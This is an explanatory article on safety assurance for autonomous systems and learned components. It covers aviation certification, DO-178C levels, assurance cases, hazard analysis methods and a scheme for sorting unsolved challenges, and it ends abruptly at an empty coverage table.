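# Assurance challenges for autonomous systems: which are solved, which are unsolved in general, and which are specific to autonomy

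## What assurance is and how safety-critical systems are approved

Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a required property, and the work that produces it. Here the property is mainly safety, in systems that can injure or kill people when they go wrong, such as aircraft controls, railway signals, reactor protection and, more recently, driverless cars and drones. Before such a system enters service, its maker has to give a regulator or another assessor good reasons to believe that it is safe enough. Autonomous systems share the existing difficulties of doing this and have new ones, which arise mostly because makers train these systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour.

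### Basic terms

An automatic garage door illustrates the main terms. Assurance is the confidence in the door's safety that a parent wants before letting children play near it. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the door closing while a child is standing underneath. Risk combines the chance that a hazard ends in an accident with the severity of that accident, so a heavy door that closes fast on a busy driveway carries more risk than a light, slow one. Safety is different from reliability. *Safety-Critical Systems* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of a car that often fails to start, which may be perfectly safe but very unreliable.

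Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements. If the door has to stop and reverse within half a second of touching something, an engineer can verify this by putting a block under the door and timing it. Validation checks that the requirements, and the system built to them, suit the real use. A door that meets the half-second requirement could still fail validation if half a second is too long to be safe for a toddler, or if the door ought to stop before it touches anyone.

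The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant and approved to operate. It might be a private garage with mains power and no public footpath across the entrance for the door, or one campus route in daylight at low speed for a driverless shuttle. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. The door's case would use the timing tests, the motor's maintenance record and the installation rules to support the claim that the door will not crush anyone.

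"Acceptably" leaves room for judgement, and Thomas treats how safe is safe enough as a social question. British law requires employers to reduce a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Aviation regulators express acceptable risk in numbers.

### One flight-control function, from hazard to decision

Suppose a manufacturer designs a computer to move an airliner's elevators, the hinged tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the aircraft, and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to get that approval.

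The process starts with a functional hazard assessment. Early in the project, engineers review what the function does and what would happen if it stopped, worked incorrectly, or acted without a command. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, notes that the last two are often more serious than loss of the function. For example, if the elevator computer stops and a backup takes over, the pilots may only have extra work, but if it pushes the nose hard down just after take-off, everyone on board may die. The engineers assign each failure to one of five severity classes, and the class determines how often that failure is allowed to happen.

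| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour, roughly | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |
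| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

DO-178C is the aviation industry's standard for airborne software. Its objectives are the planning, review, testing and documentation tasks that developers have to complete at each level. The classes and rates come from the FAA, and the numbers of objectives come from Rapita Systems, a supplier of testing tools.

Rushby gives a derivation for the figure 10⁻⁹, or one failure in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about 10⁷ hours. The derivation assumes that each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. If none of those hundred failures is to happen in the life of the fleet, each can occur at a rate of at most about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Modern fleets are much larger and fly more, but regulators have kept the number.

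Engineers derive the design and its safety requirements from this ceiling. The FAA tells them to assume that any single part can fail, however improbable the failure, and rejects any design in which one such failure would be catastrophic. The manufacturer might therefore install three elevator computers with separate wiring, so that two can outvote a faulty third. Multiple failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, so three computers that share a power supply earn little credit for redundancy. The engineers then set requirements for each part, for instance that the elevators stay within half a degree of the commanded position. Validating these requirements means checking that they are complete and correct, using simulator or flight tests where analysis leaves doubt.

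Hardware and software need different treatment from here on. A bearing wears out, and the history of similar bearings gives a failure rate to use in the calculation. Software does not wear out. Its faults are mistakes that people made in specifying, designing or coding it, and they cause a failure whenever the triggering circumstances arise. Engineers therefore call these failures systematic rather than random. Developers of simple systems can find such mistakes by exhaustive testing. For complex systems, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because it would take too many tests. It relies instead on development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. How rigorous this work is depends on how bad a failure could be, and each grade of rigour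 is called an integrity level. The elevator software gets Level A because its failure could be catastrophic.

The developers then write detailed software requirements, write the code, and keep records that trace each requirement to its code and tests. They derive the tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. People independent of the development team do some of the checks. All this is verification, and its products go to the FAA as evidence.

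The FAA then decides whether the design complies with the regulations. It makes this decision for a complete aircraft or engine, never for the software alone, because, as Rushby explains, experience has taught regulators that many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between supposedly separate systems. Designated engineering representatives, whom the FAA approves but the companies employ, do much of the oversight during the process. The FAA treats a calculated probability below the ceiling as evidence that supplements engineering judgement and may not be enough to show compliance.

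### Why stricter levels demand more evidence

The columns of the table do not obviously belong together. The ceilings are failure rates, whereas the objectives are all about correctness, and a higher level mostly means doing more of them. Rushby asks how more evidence of correctness could justify belief in a lower failure rate. His answer, which builds on earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that an assessor is really judging whether the software might be perfect, in the sense that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Perfect software cannot fail, so only the imperfect case contributes:

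P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, given that it is imperfect)

Each additional review or test that finds nothing wrong reduces the first factor, the probability that the software is imperfect. Industries differ in which factor they rely on. Nuclear regulators set the first factor to 1 and ask for enough random testing to show that the second, the probability that imperfect software fails, is below about one in a thousand per demand. Aviation in effect sets the second factor to 1 and relies entirely on the first, which is why Level A requires so much work.

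The reasoning explains the direction of the scale but does not justify its individual steps. Thomas objects that nobody has evidence for how standards assign particular practices to particular levels, or that adding another set of practices divides the failure rate by ten. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, accept that aviation software has a good safety record but say that little is known about whether the standards themselves work.

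### Following a standard or arguing a case

The elevator computer was approved mainly through standards. DO-178C sets objectives and leaves developers fairly free to choose their methods. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety functions in industrial systems, has four safety integrity levels. For functions that run continuously, the lowest level allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. ISO 26262 covers the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. Such standards are often not legally required. The European guidance, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017), allows an applicant to use another method if it gives equivalent software safety and the agency approves it.

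The applicant can instead argue the case directly. The following small, invented example concerns a hazard that Rushby mentions, fire in an aircraft's cargo hold. To address it, the designers fit a system that automatically detects and puts out fires.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An uncontrolled cargo fire happens no more than about once in 10⁹ flight hours | Fires start about 3.5 times in 10⁸ flight hours, so the system may fail in at most about one fire in 35; whatever starts a fire does not also disable the system | The fire rate that the FAA accepts for such analyses; fire tests in a full-size hold; failure records of the parts; analysis of shared causes |
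| The system adds no comparable danger of its own | If it discharges by accident, the aircraft stays controllable and the cabin air stays breathable | Fault analysis; a discharge test on the ground |

Standards usually lack the argument, the middle column. An applicant who follows DO-178C produces a great deal of evidence, and the regulation supplies the claim, but the committee that wrote the standard worked out the argument in its meetings and did not record it. Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*, set out to reconstruct the assurance case implicit in the standard. The omission matters when somebody wants to change a method. Rushby's example is modified condition/decision coverage, a Level A test criterion under which tests written from the requirements must exercise the code's branching logic very thoroughly. The criterion also forces developers to write very detailed requirements, and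 it exposes code that no requirement accounts for. A substitute that tested just as thoroughly could lose both benefits without anyone noticing.

Standards draw on the experience of a whole industry, and Rushby holds that a system built to one is very likely to be adequately safe if it resembles the systems the standard's writers had in mind. But standards change slowly. The 1992 edition of the aviation software standard had no successor until DO-178C came out in December 2011, and regulators recognised DO-178C in 2013. A safety case can fit one system closely and accommodate new techniques, but it doesn't draw on a whole industry's experience in the same way, and a bad one can be approved. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found its safety case worthless.

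The size of assurance cases is another difficulty. Thomas cites a rule of thumb from the US National Academies that reviewing a case should cost at most a tenth as much as building it. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a 200-page preliminary case for airport surface surveillance. In practice the two approaches overlap. Sivakumar and colleagues describe producers who increasingly have to write assurance cases to show regulators that they have complied with standards such as ISO 26262.

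### Autonomous systems and learned components

An autonomous system chooses its actions without step-by-step human direction. A delivery drone that finds its own way round a crane chooses much more than an autopilot that only holds the altitude a pilot has selected. Autonomy does not require learning, since programmers can write the rules for a driverless train by hand. But many current systems contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data. This is usually a neural network, which computes its output from its input using a very large set of adjustable numbers.

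To build a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, developers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training program repeatedly runs the network on these examples and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. The developers keep some images out of training as test data, which they use to estimate how often the finished network is wrong. They often hold back a third set, called validation data, to choose between versions of the network. "Validation" here has a much narrower meaning than it does for engineers.

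In offline learning, training ends before the component enters service, and its learned parameters stay fixed until the developers release an update, so the network in the car is the one the assessor examined. In online learning, the component keeps adjusting itself in use, and after a month it may behave differently from the tested version.

According to Sivakumar and colleagues, the main difference from older systems is that a learned component's safety may depend on the examples chosen for its training set rather than on safety requirements that developers write and build to. Because people cannot fully explain how such a component reaches its output, it is hard to show that it made a safe decision for the right reasons.

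### What conventional approval assumes

The approval chain for the elevator computer works because several things are true of elevator computers. Engineers seldom have to state them.

1. People can write the requirements down. Ashmore and Sharp (2022), in *Generic Assurance Topics for Any Type of Programmable Content*, suggest that the intended behaviour of a program is constrained enough for a set of requirements to capture it, and current practice also supposes that engineers can break large requirements into small ones that they can test. "Hold the commanded position to within half a degree" is such a requirement. "Recognise a pedestrian" is much harder to break down.

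2. Engineers can read the design and trace it to the requirements. When testers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, they assume, as Ashmore and Sharp point out, that different behaviours come from the structure of the code and not from data. In a neural network the code is short and much the same from one task to the next, and nearly all the behaviour is in the trained numbers.

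3. The environment has bounds. The FAA asks applicants to consider the aircraft's normal operating envelope, emergency procedures, and outside conditions such as turbulence and lightning, but only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent have established. It even publishes accepted probabilities for some of them, among them one in a hundred flights for a crosswind above 20 knots at take-off or landing. City streets come with no comparable table.

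4. A trained person is often there to step in. If a warning is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the FAA lets the analysis treat the crew's corrective action as satisfactorily accomplished. The applicant first has to check with pilots and human-factors specialists that the crew will notice the warning and can act in time, but does not have to calculate the probability of a mistake, which the FAA does not consider feasible at present. A car with nobody in the driver's seat cannot use this allowance.

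## How the challenges are sorted into three classes

A developer seeking approval for a driverless car faces many safety problems. Aviation and the railways dealt with some of them decades ago. Others have troubled engineers on every complex system, and some appeared only when machines started to learn from data and choose their own actions. The first class contains the problems that assessors already accept a method for dealing with. The other two classes divide the remaining problems by whether they would exist without autonomy or learning.

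### The two questions

The acceptance question is whether a method exists that produces evidence assessors accept. The answer is yes only if engineers have used the method on real systems and a regulator or other assessor treats its results as a reason for approval. A promising research result is not enough. If the answer is yes, the problem counts as solved, even if the work is slow and expensive.

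Published guidance alone does not meet this standard. The Safety of Autonomous Systems Working Group (SASWG), part of a British professional network called the Safety-Critical Systems Club, writes objectives for developers to meet. Developers had tried these objectives on a number of projects by the time of the third edition, *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SASWG, 2022), but the group did not yet consider them "proven through use". Approval of a particular system does not meet the standard either. *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)*, a list of open problems from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, notes that because the regulations give no grounds for refusal, some systems are approved even though there is no agreed way to assess them. The workshop report *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*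 (2025), which draws on talks by six regulatory and assurance bodies, still calls for established benchmarks and standards.

If no accepted method exists for a challenge, the next test is whether the problem would remain open if conventional code or a human operator replaced the learned component. If it would, the problem is unsolved in general. Otherwise, it is unsolved and specific to autonomy.

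Conventional code here means code, like the elevator computer's, whose response to each situation engineers specified in advance. A hand-written planner does not count because it works out its own sequence of actions, so the system would still be autonomous. The test also allows a human as the substitute because nobody can write satisfactory rules for some tasks, such as recognising a pedestrian. If the problem remains unsolved with at least one of the two substitutes, autonomy did not create it, and it belongs in the class of problems that are unsolved in general.

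Suppose the maker of the garage door adds a camera and a neural network that stops the door when a child is near. The motor's relay might stick, but that problem is solved because engineers can use known failure rates and duplicate parts to deal with it. The maker's list of hazards might be incomplete. That problem is unsolved in general, because nobody has a method for showing that such a list is complete, with or without the camera. The training pictures might include too few toddlers in winter coats. That problem is specific to autonomy, because it disappears if a pressure-sensitive strip or a parent with a switch replaces the network.

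### Difficulty and origin

The three classes combine two published distinctions, one about how hard a problem is and one about where it comes from. No single author proposed the combined scheme.

*The State of Solutions for Autonomous Systems Safety* (Alexander, Ashmore and Banks, 2018), written on behalf of the working group, sorts problems into three classes by difficulty. The easiest are close to being solved, since engineers mostly have the techniques and need to agree on how to apply them. In the middle class, it is not clear how to solve the problems because several approaches compete and none stands out. The hardest are not demonstrably solvable, and there are reasons to think they have no solution. The group would leave the easiest problems to developers and regulators, who can negotiate an answer while a product is in development. It wants applied research on the middle class and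 basic research on the hardest, and it intends to tell developers plainly that the hardest are intractable for now, so that they don't waste effort on them. Alexander and colleagues doubt that anyone could safely deploy anything of note by solving only the easiest problems.

Even the easiest of these problems is beyond current practice. The difficulty scale therefore subdivides only the unsolved problems, those for which the answer to the acceptance question is no.

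The distinction about origin comes from a separate principle in the same paper. Autonomous systems inherit essentially all the safety concerns of conventional ones, and Alexander and colleagues argue that a group on autonomy wastes its members' and readers' time if it dwells on those concerns. The group's terms of reference, Alexander (2018), in *SCSC Autonomous Systems Safety Working Group*, therefore commit the group to guidance "tightly focussed on challenges unique to autonomy". Engineers can handle some of the inherited concerns, but others are unsolved. The group didn't need to separate the two because it meant to leave both to other people's standards. When they are separated, the unsolved ones form the class of problems that are unsolved in general.

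Examples from Alexander and colleagues show why that class is useful. They count unforeseen hazards and confidence in new kinds of computer hardware among the hardest problems. The hardware problem does not depend on autonomy, because safety engineers already have trouble with multi-core processors, whatever software runs on them.

SASWG has also sorted problems by industry. Its *Safety-Related Challenges for Autonomous Systems* (2018) aims to identify challenges that affect a range of systems and industries and would take considerable effort to resolve. According to a summary on the wiki page *Safety*, the paper's headings are air, automotive, defence and maritime. In aviation, the pilot's senses no longer serve as a check on the aircraft's health, while car makers have to ensure that a driver is ready to take over. Sorting by industry suits a regulator who deals with only one, but it separates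 these two problems, which both concern what a person used to contribute.

### A scan with no safe default

Alexander and colleagues use an invented medical device as their example. When a patient's records show that a scan is needed, conventional software prepares the image and a neural network assigns it to one of three categories. *Re-Image* requests another scan, for example because the image is poor. *Treatment* starts a course of treatment with unpleasant and possibly serious side effects. *All-Clear* means that no further action is needed. The network does not change after training, so the same image always produces the same output.

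Many machines have a safe state to fall back on; the garage door, for example, can stop. The scan has no safe state, because every wrong output harms someone. An unnecessary *Re-Image* wastes resources, worries a healthy patient and delays treatment for a sick one. A false *All-Clear* leaves an illness untreated, and a false *Treatment* causes side effects for no benefit. The designers therefore cannot make the device safe by programming it to choose the cautious option when in doubt.

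In other respects the device is unrealistically simple. It receives one kind of picture, from approved scanners, and has three possible outputs. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this but still find it an intriguing challenge, because if engineers cannot show that even this device is safe, they may have little chance of doing so for driverless cars or robot surgeons. The table applies the two questions to five of the device's problems.

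| Problem | Difficulty in 2018 | Do assessors accept a method? | Does it remain with fixed rules or a radiologist? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The image-preparation software has coding errors | Outside the analysis; traditional techniques apply | Yes | Question not needed | Solved |
| Scans in use differ from the training and test data | Close to solving | Not for safety-critical use | No | Specific to autonomy |
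| The data for the final check are not independent enough of the developers' data | Not clear how to solve | No | No | Specific to autonomy |
| Staff come to trust the output and stop cross-checking it | Close to solving | No | Yes, with fixed rules | General |
| The safety argument omits a hazard that nobody foresaw | Not demonstrably solvable | No | Yes, with either | General |

How hard a challenge is to solve is independent of where it comes from. Alexander and colleagues rate both unfamiliar scans and over-trusting staff as close to being solved, but only unfamiliar scans are a problem of learning. The hospital can truthfully call the device advisory only if staff have their own way of checking its advice, and if an inquiry would not automatically blame a doctor who overrode it and turned out to be wrong. Both conditions would also apply to a program with fixed rules, because neither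 depends on how the device arrived at its advice.

Radiologists also learn from past scans and meet unfamiliar ones, so the radiologist's column reflects a difference in evidence. Hospitals accept training courses and examinations as grounds for letting a person read new scans, but there is not yet an accepted method for neural networks. Alexander and colleagues explain that tests of people work because examiners rely on the way people extend what they have learned to new situations. Neural networks extend it differently, and a change to an image too small for a person to notice can change the output completely. Alexander and colleagues therefore reject the suggestion that assessors could examine an autonomous system as they examine a person.

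A familiar method can also provide some of the evidence without solving the problem. A clinician could re-read one scan in every hundred, as a biscuit factory samples its biscuits. The hospital would learn how often the clinician and the network disagree, but that would be the network's error rate only if the clinician were always right. Recording how many patients with an *All-Clear* later report symptoms would be a better check, but it would take longer and raise ethical questions.

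### Ten challenges from defence testing

*The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems* (Haugh, Sparrow and Tate, 2018) lists ten challenges "specific to or exacerbated in" autonomous systems. It was written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Department of Defense, and the list comes from training materials that the department was preparing. The quoted phrase combines challenges that are specific to autonomy with challenges that autonomy makes worse, and the substitution question separates the two. None of the ten had an adequate general method at the time, so the table applies only the substitution question, and its placements are provisional.

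| Challenge | What testers need to do | With conventional code or a human operator | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumenting machine thinking | Find out whether perception, reasoning or choice of action caused an error | Engineers can trace the program's logic | Specific |
| Linking performance to behaviours | Work out which behaviours make a mission succeed | Remains: it is just as hard to say which players win a football match | General |
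| Comparing AI models to reality | Check that the system's internal picture of the world holds the right information | Fixed control code needs only a narrow model, which engineers can check | Specific |
| Concept of operations and training as design features | Settle tactics and operator training before the design is final | Operators can work out tactics after the design is complete | Specific, partly organisational |
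| Human trust | Measure how people's attitudes to the machine affect the team | Remains with any automation | General |
| Elevated safety concerns and asymmetric hazard | Test unfinished software that operates a dangerous machine | Costly errors remain; an operator's common sense returns | Split |
| Exploitable vulnerabilities | Find new ways to attack the system | Ordinary cyberattacks remain; attacks on training do not | Split |
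| Emergent behaviour | Foresee behaviour that arises from complex surroundings | Remains: simple trading programs have caused sudden market crashes | General |
| Post-fielding changes | Predict how learning in service will alter the system | Fixed code changes only when developers release an update | Specific |
| Verification and validation of training data | Show that the data are representative and the labels correct | There are no training data | Specific |

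Haugh and colleagues compare the second challenge, crediting behaviours for an outcome, to team sport, and this comparison determines its class. If coaches cannot say which players are responsible for a win, the difficulty does not come from machines. The example of the trading programs is from Alexander and colleagues.

Two of the challenges fall into more than one class because each covers several problems, and only a narrow problem can be classified clearly. Some attacks, for example, are not specific to autonomy. A forged message can deceive a human operator, and an intruder might corrupt the software on a conventional aircraft. But a drone might make an avoidance manoeuvre every time an attacker tricks it into sensing an obstacle, whereas a human pilot would soon become suspicious.

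Even the classification of machine thinking is open to question. Haugh and colleagues say that people were already losing the ability to follow the logic of conventional software as it grew. They still see machine learning as a break with the past, because a trained network contains no procedural logic to trace. Testers therefore need a different kind of tool for a network than for a conventional program, even one so large that it is hard to test.

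### Sorting by cause and by timescale

Later schemes divide the problems differently. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), from a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, considers only verification and traces its difficulties to two causes, uncertainty and context. Uncertainty is mainly the designers' limited knowledge of the places where the system will work. Context is the legal, ethical and social circumstances of each decision. Designers used to deal with legal, ethical and social obligations in advance. But a care robot that correctly detects that a patient needs help may then have to decide whom to call and how to obtain the patient's consent. Its decisions themselves therefore have to meet these obligations, and engineers have to verify that they do.

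The substitution question puts these causes in different classes. Part of the uncertainty is general, because conventional systems can also meet conditions that their designers did not anticipate. Context is mostly specific to autonomy, because a nurse in the robot's place would have professional training and a licence that regulators already accept.

Leahy and colleagues also group their recommendations by the part of verification each would improve, and rank them by how soon a broadly usable solution is likely, without giving dates. The ranking resembles the 2018 difficulty scale, but it applies to proposed research rather than to the problems themselves.

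They regard artificial intelligence as somewhat separate from their subject, which is systems that make their own decisions in complex environments. Such systems need not be particularly intelligent. One of their examples is a vehicle with weakened brakes. A monitor can detect that the vehicle no longer slows as it should, but something must still decide whether to brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions or stop altogether. This problem would arise even without learned components, but a human driver would remove it, so the third class covers autonomy as well as learning. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, the report of an expert seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) instead distinguish autonomous systems from ordinary safety-critical ones by their use of learned components in safety-critical functions.

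*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop in June 2024, presents the newest of the schemes. Following earlier work, it classifies challenges as external or internal to the system under development. External challenges include modelling an unpredictable environment, dealing with components whose workings developers cannot see, and producing evidence that satisfies certifiers and the public. Internal challenges follow from how developers build the system. Explicit rules are usually easier to inspect and verify than learned components, which usually cope better with large problems. Groups of robots that reorganise themselves also cause internal challenges.

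This division helps developers see where to look, but it does not show whether a problem comes from autonomy. An external challenge may predate autonomy, because makers of conventional systems also buy components that they cannot inspect. Robots that reorganise themselves pose a challenge that does come from autonomy, but it is classed as internal.

Farrell and colleagues also distinguish challenges for which researchers know techniques that industry does not regularly use from challenges that remain unresolved even in research. A known but unused technique still fails the acceptance question, because no assessor has come to rely on it. The software libraries that developers use to build neural networks are a different case. In 2018 Alexander and colleagues knew of none written to safety-critical standards, and called this a market problem rather than a technical one. Accepted methods for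 writing such software exist, but somebody has to pay for using them. The problem is therefore arguably solved, even though a developer who needed such a library at the time could not have bought one.

### Objections to the sorting

Autonomy often makes existing problems worse. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that many of their points also apply to conventional systems, but matter more when a system makes decisions with little human oversight. Classifying problems only by whether autonomy created them doesn't show how much worse it has made them. For example, driverless cars from different makers might each be safe alone but interact dangerously on the same road. Calling this a general problem could suggest that driverless cars make no difference to it.

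A problem's class describes its origin, not its severity. Origin matters in practice because a developer cannot escape a general problem by replacing the network with simpler code, but can look for partial answers in other industries. Under the substitution question, the worst cases of aggravation count as specific. If an accepted method works for the conventional version of a system but fails for the autonomous one, the problem disappears on substitution, however old it is. The remaining cases are problems that nobody could solve before and that autonomy has made more serious, such as keeping a human supervisor attentive. These need a note on severity beside their class.

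A more radical objection is that nothing about autonomy is unique. Ashmore and Sharp listed assurance topics for anything programmable, including quantum computers and computers made of biological material. Each of the working group's 19 objectives for the software and hardware of learned components fitted under one of these topics. If machine learning raised a unique problem, one might expect at least one objective not to fit.

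Ashmore and Sharp warn against reading too much into such a simple comparison. The topics are also very broad. One of them is that a program may do something its requirements do not mention, which can happen with both the elevator computer and a neural network. Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise helps with the elevator computer but reveals very little about a network. The two systems therefore need different methods for the same topic, and the sorting depends on methods. Ashmore and Sharp also believe that many people tie the established principles of software safety closely to traditional software, with its step-by-step breakdown of requirements, and that the principles are therefore not ideally suited to new kinds of programmable content.

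The working group's web page, SCSC's *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group*, now describes guidance that "reflects emerging best practice" and no longer mentions challenges unique to autonomy. This is weak evidence that the group has changed its mind, because SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) still focuses on matters directly related to autonomy and leaves general safety engineering to other standards.

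The answers also depend on the application. A hospital can require every image to come from an approved scanner, but a car maker cannot control what appears in front of the camera. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy asks how to judge whether a robot that avoids obstacles well in a factory would also do so in a hospital. Alexander and colleagues expect solutions to appear first for specific tasks and environments, and think general ones will rarely be practical until many special cases have been solved.

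Assigning a challenge to a class requires stating the system's use and operational design domain. Without these, "unsolved" can only mean that no method works across the usual range of applications, and a particular project may still have an answer. Developers can therefore legitimately avoid some problems by restricting how a system is used. For example, limiting a shuttle to one fenced route may make an accepted method sufficient, but it also makes the shuttle less useful.

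The first principle of the working group (SASWG) is that the distinction between autonomous and automatic systems is not useful, and that the group should study whatever systems currently make a convincing safety argument difficult. In 2022, SASWG deliberately left "autonomous" undefined because it believed that people can usually recognise an autonomous system and that debates about definitions are largely uninformative. The principle seems to undermine the sorting into three classes, because it is hard to see how a problem could be specific to autonomy if nobody can say where autonomy begins.

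Others keep the distinction between automated and autonomous systems. McDermid (2020), in *Assuring Autonomy*, a presentation on safety research at York, reserves "autonomous" for systems that face an open world, complex decisions and uncertainty, which excludes kettles that switch themselves off and gearboxes that adapt to the driver. Leahy and colleagues base the distinction on the environment. They call a robot in an assembly plant automated, even if it works independently and intelligently, because the plant controls the robot's surroundings so strictly that engineers can predict every decision.

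These definitions leave borderline cases, such as a warehouse robot that shares some of its aisles with people. An engineer can apply the substitution question without settling them, because it compares two versions of one function rather than two kinds of system. For the warehouse robot, the engineer would ask what would change if fixed rules or a driver steered it. The working group also needs such a comparison, since it rejects the distinction between systems but still wants to concentrate on problems specific to autonomy. A poor substitute can still mislead. If the engineer replaces a learned route planner with a hand-written one that is equally free to choose its route, the problems caused by that freedom will remain and wrongly look general.

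## What existing practice already handles

Most of a driverless shuttle consists of conventional parts, such as brakes, doors, batteries, a radio link and hand-written code. Engineers were building these safely into trains and aircraft long before vehicles used neural networks. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) argues that established safety engineering still applies to autonomous systems. Developers still have to look for single points of failure, for instance, and remove them or limit their effects. The paper gives London's Docklands Light Railway as an example of an older autonomous system. Its trains run automatically, but barriers keep people off the tracks and signals control the traffic. Such railways have good safety records.

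### Finding what could go wrong

A fault tree starts from a dangerous event and works back to its causes. Suppose the event is that the shuttle does not brake on command. The shuttle has two hydraulic brake circuits, and either can stop it. Both must fail for the event to occur, so the analyst joins the two failures with an AND gate. One electrical supply powers the valves of both circuits. Its failure alone would disable the brakes, so the analyst adds this failure through an OR gate.

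The analyst then adds failure rates (the ones here are invented). If each circuit fails on one trip in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in 100 million trips. If the shared supply fails on one trip in a million, the shuttle loses its brakes about once in a million trips, a hundred times as often as it would if only the circuits could fail. Giving each circuit its own supply would reduce this rate, while adding a third circuit would hardly change it.

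Failure modes and effects analysis works in the opposite direction. Engineers list the parts, note the ways each is known to fail, and trace the effects on the whole system. In Thomas's example, a valve may stick open or shut. He adds that rigorous techniques exist but that most analyses rely on intuition and judgement.

In a guideword study, or HAZOP, a team looks for ways a system could deviate from what it is meant to do. The team takes one intended action at a time and applies a fixed list of words to it, such as "no", "more", "late" and "reverse". For the brake command, "late" leads the team to consider a collision, and "more" leads it to consider an emergency stop that throws standing passengers to the floor. The team records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation. The method comes from the chemical industry. Using a fixed list makes the search repeatable and lets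 an outsider check it.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT, starts from a diagram of who or what controls what. For each control action, analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, perform it, mistime it, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. They then look for ways this could happen. Analysts can use STPA to find accidents in which no part breaks. For example, the shuttle's door controller and drive controller might both meet their requirements, but the shuttle could still pull away as the doors reopen because the message about the doors arrives a moment late. Engineers use STPA in several industries, but it is newer than the other methods and safety standards rely on it less.

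These methods give assessors an orderly account of the hazards the team found. None can show that the team found every hazard, a problem that remains unsolved in general.

### Redundancy and its limits

Once the analysis has identified a dangerous single failure, designers usually duplicate the part. One exception Thomas mentions is a helicopter's rotor blades, which designers cannot duplicate and so must make extremely unlikely to fail. Redundancy works well against random hardware failures if the duplicates fail independently, and assessors have accepted calculations on this basis for decades.

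Redundancy works for worn bearings and broken wires, but developers need other methods for mistakes in code because they can't assume that separately written programs fail independently. N-version programming, which still has advocates, applies the same arithmetic to software. If three teams each wrote a program that failed once in a thousand uses, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together only once in a billion. An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson undermined the assumption of independence, and Thomas reports that later studies reached the same conclusion.

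### Three ways a program can be wrong

Ashmore and Sharp describe three failures that program assurance must guard against: the developer misunderstands the requirements, expected behaviour is missing, or unexpected behaviour is present. Suppose the shuttle may pull away only if its doors are shut and either its departure time has come or a remote operator has pressed start. A developer who takes "shut" to mean that the doors have begun to close, when the operator meant latched, has misunderstood the requirement. If the remote start never works, expected behaviour is missing. If the code also contains a forgotten maintenance mode in which the shuttle moves with its doors open, unexpected behaviour is present.

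The main defence against misunderstanding is to write requirements that are accurate, complete, consistent, unambiguous and verifiable. Requirements-based testing is a second defence. The programmer and the tester work separately from the same text, so if they interpret a word such as "shut" differently, a test fails and reveals the ambiguity. Testing does not catch the error if both misread the word in the same way.

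Requirements-based testing is also the defence against missing behaviour. Testers write at least one test for every requirement, for normal conditions and for abnormal ones such as a door sensor that sends meaningless data. Traceability records let an assessor check for requirements without tests and code without requirements.

Unexpected behaviour is harder to find with tests written from requirements, because no requirement prompts anyone to test for it. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen et al., 2001) explains that code always contains details that the top-level requirements do not settle. In its example, a program monitors a traffic light. One programmer might write it to report red when the red lamp is lit, and another to report red when neither green nor yellow is lit. The two versions agree as long as exactly one lamp is lit, but if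 the traffic light loses power, only the second reports red. A tester who has seen only the requirement does not know which version the programmer chose.

### Measuring what the tests exercised

In aviation, a tool measures structural coverage, which is how much of the code the requirements-based tests exercise. The rules are stricter for more critical software. At Levels A to C, the tests have to run every statement. At Levels A and B, they also have to make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires the tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

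The shuttle's rule for pulling away is a decision with three conditions, A and (B or C). Four tests are enough for it.

| Test | A: doors shut | B: departure time reached | C: operator pressed start | Shuttle may go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
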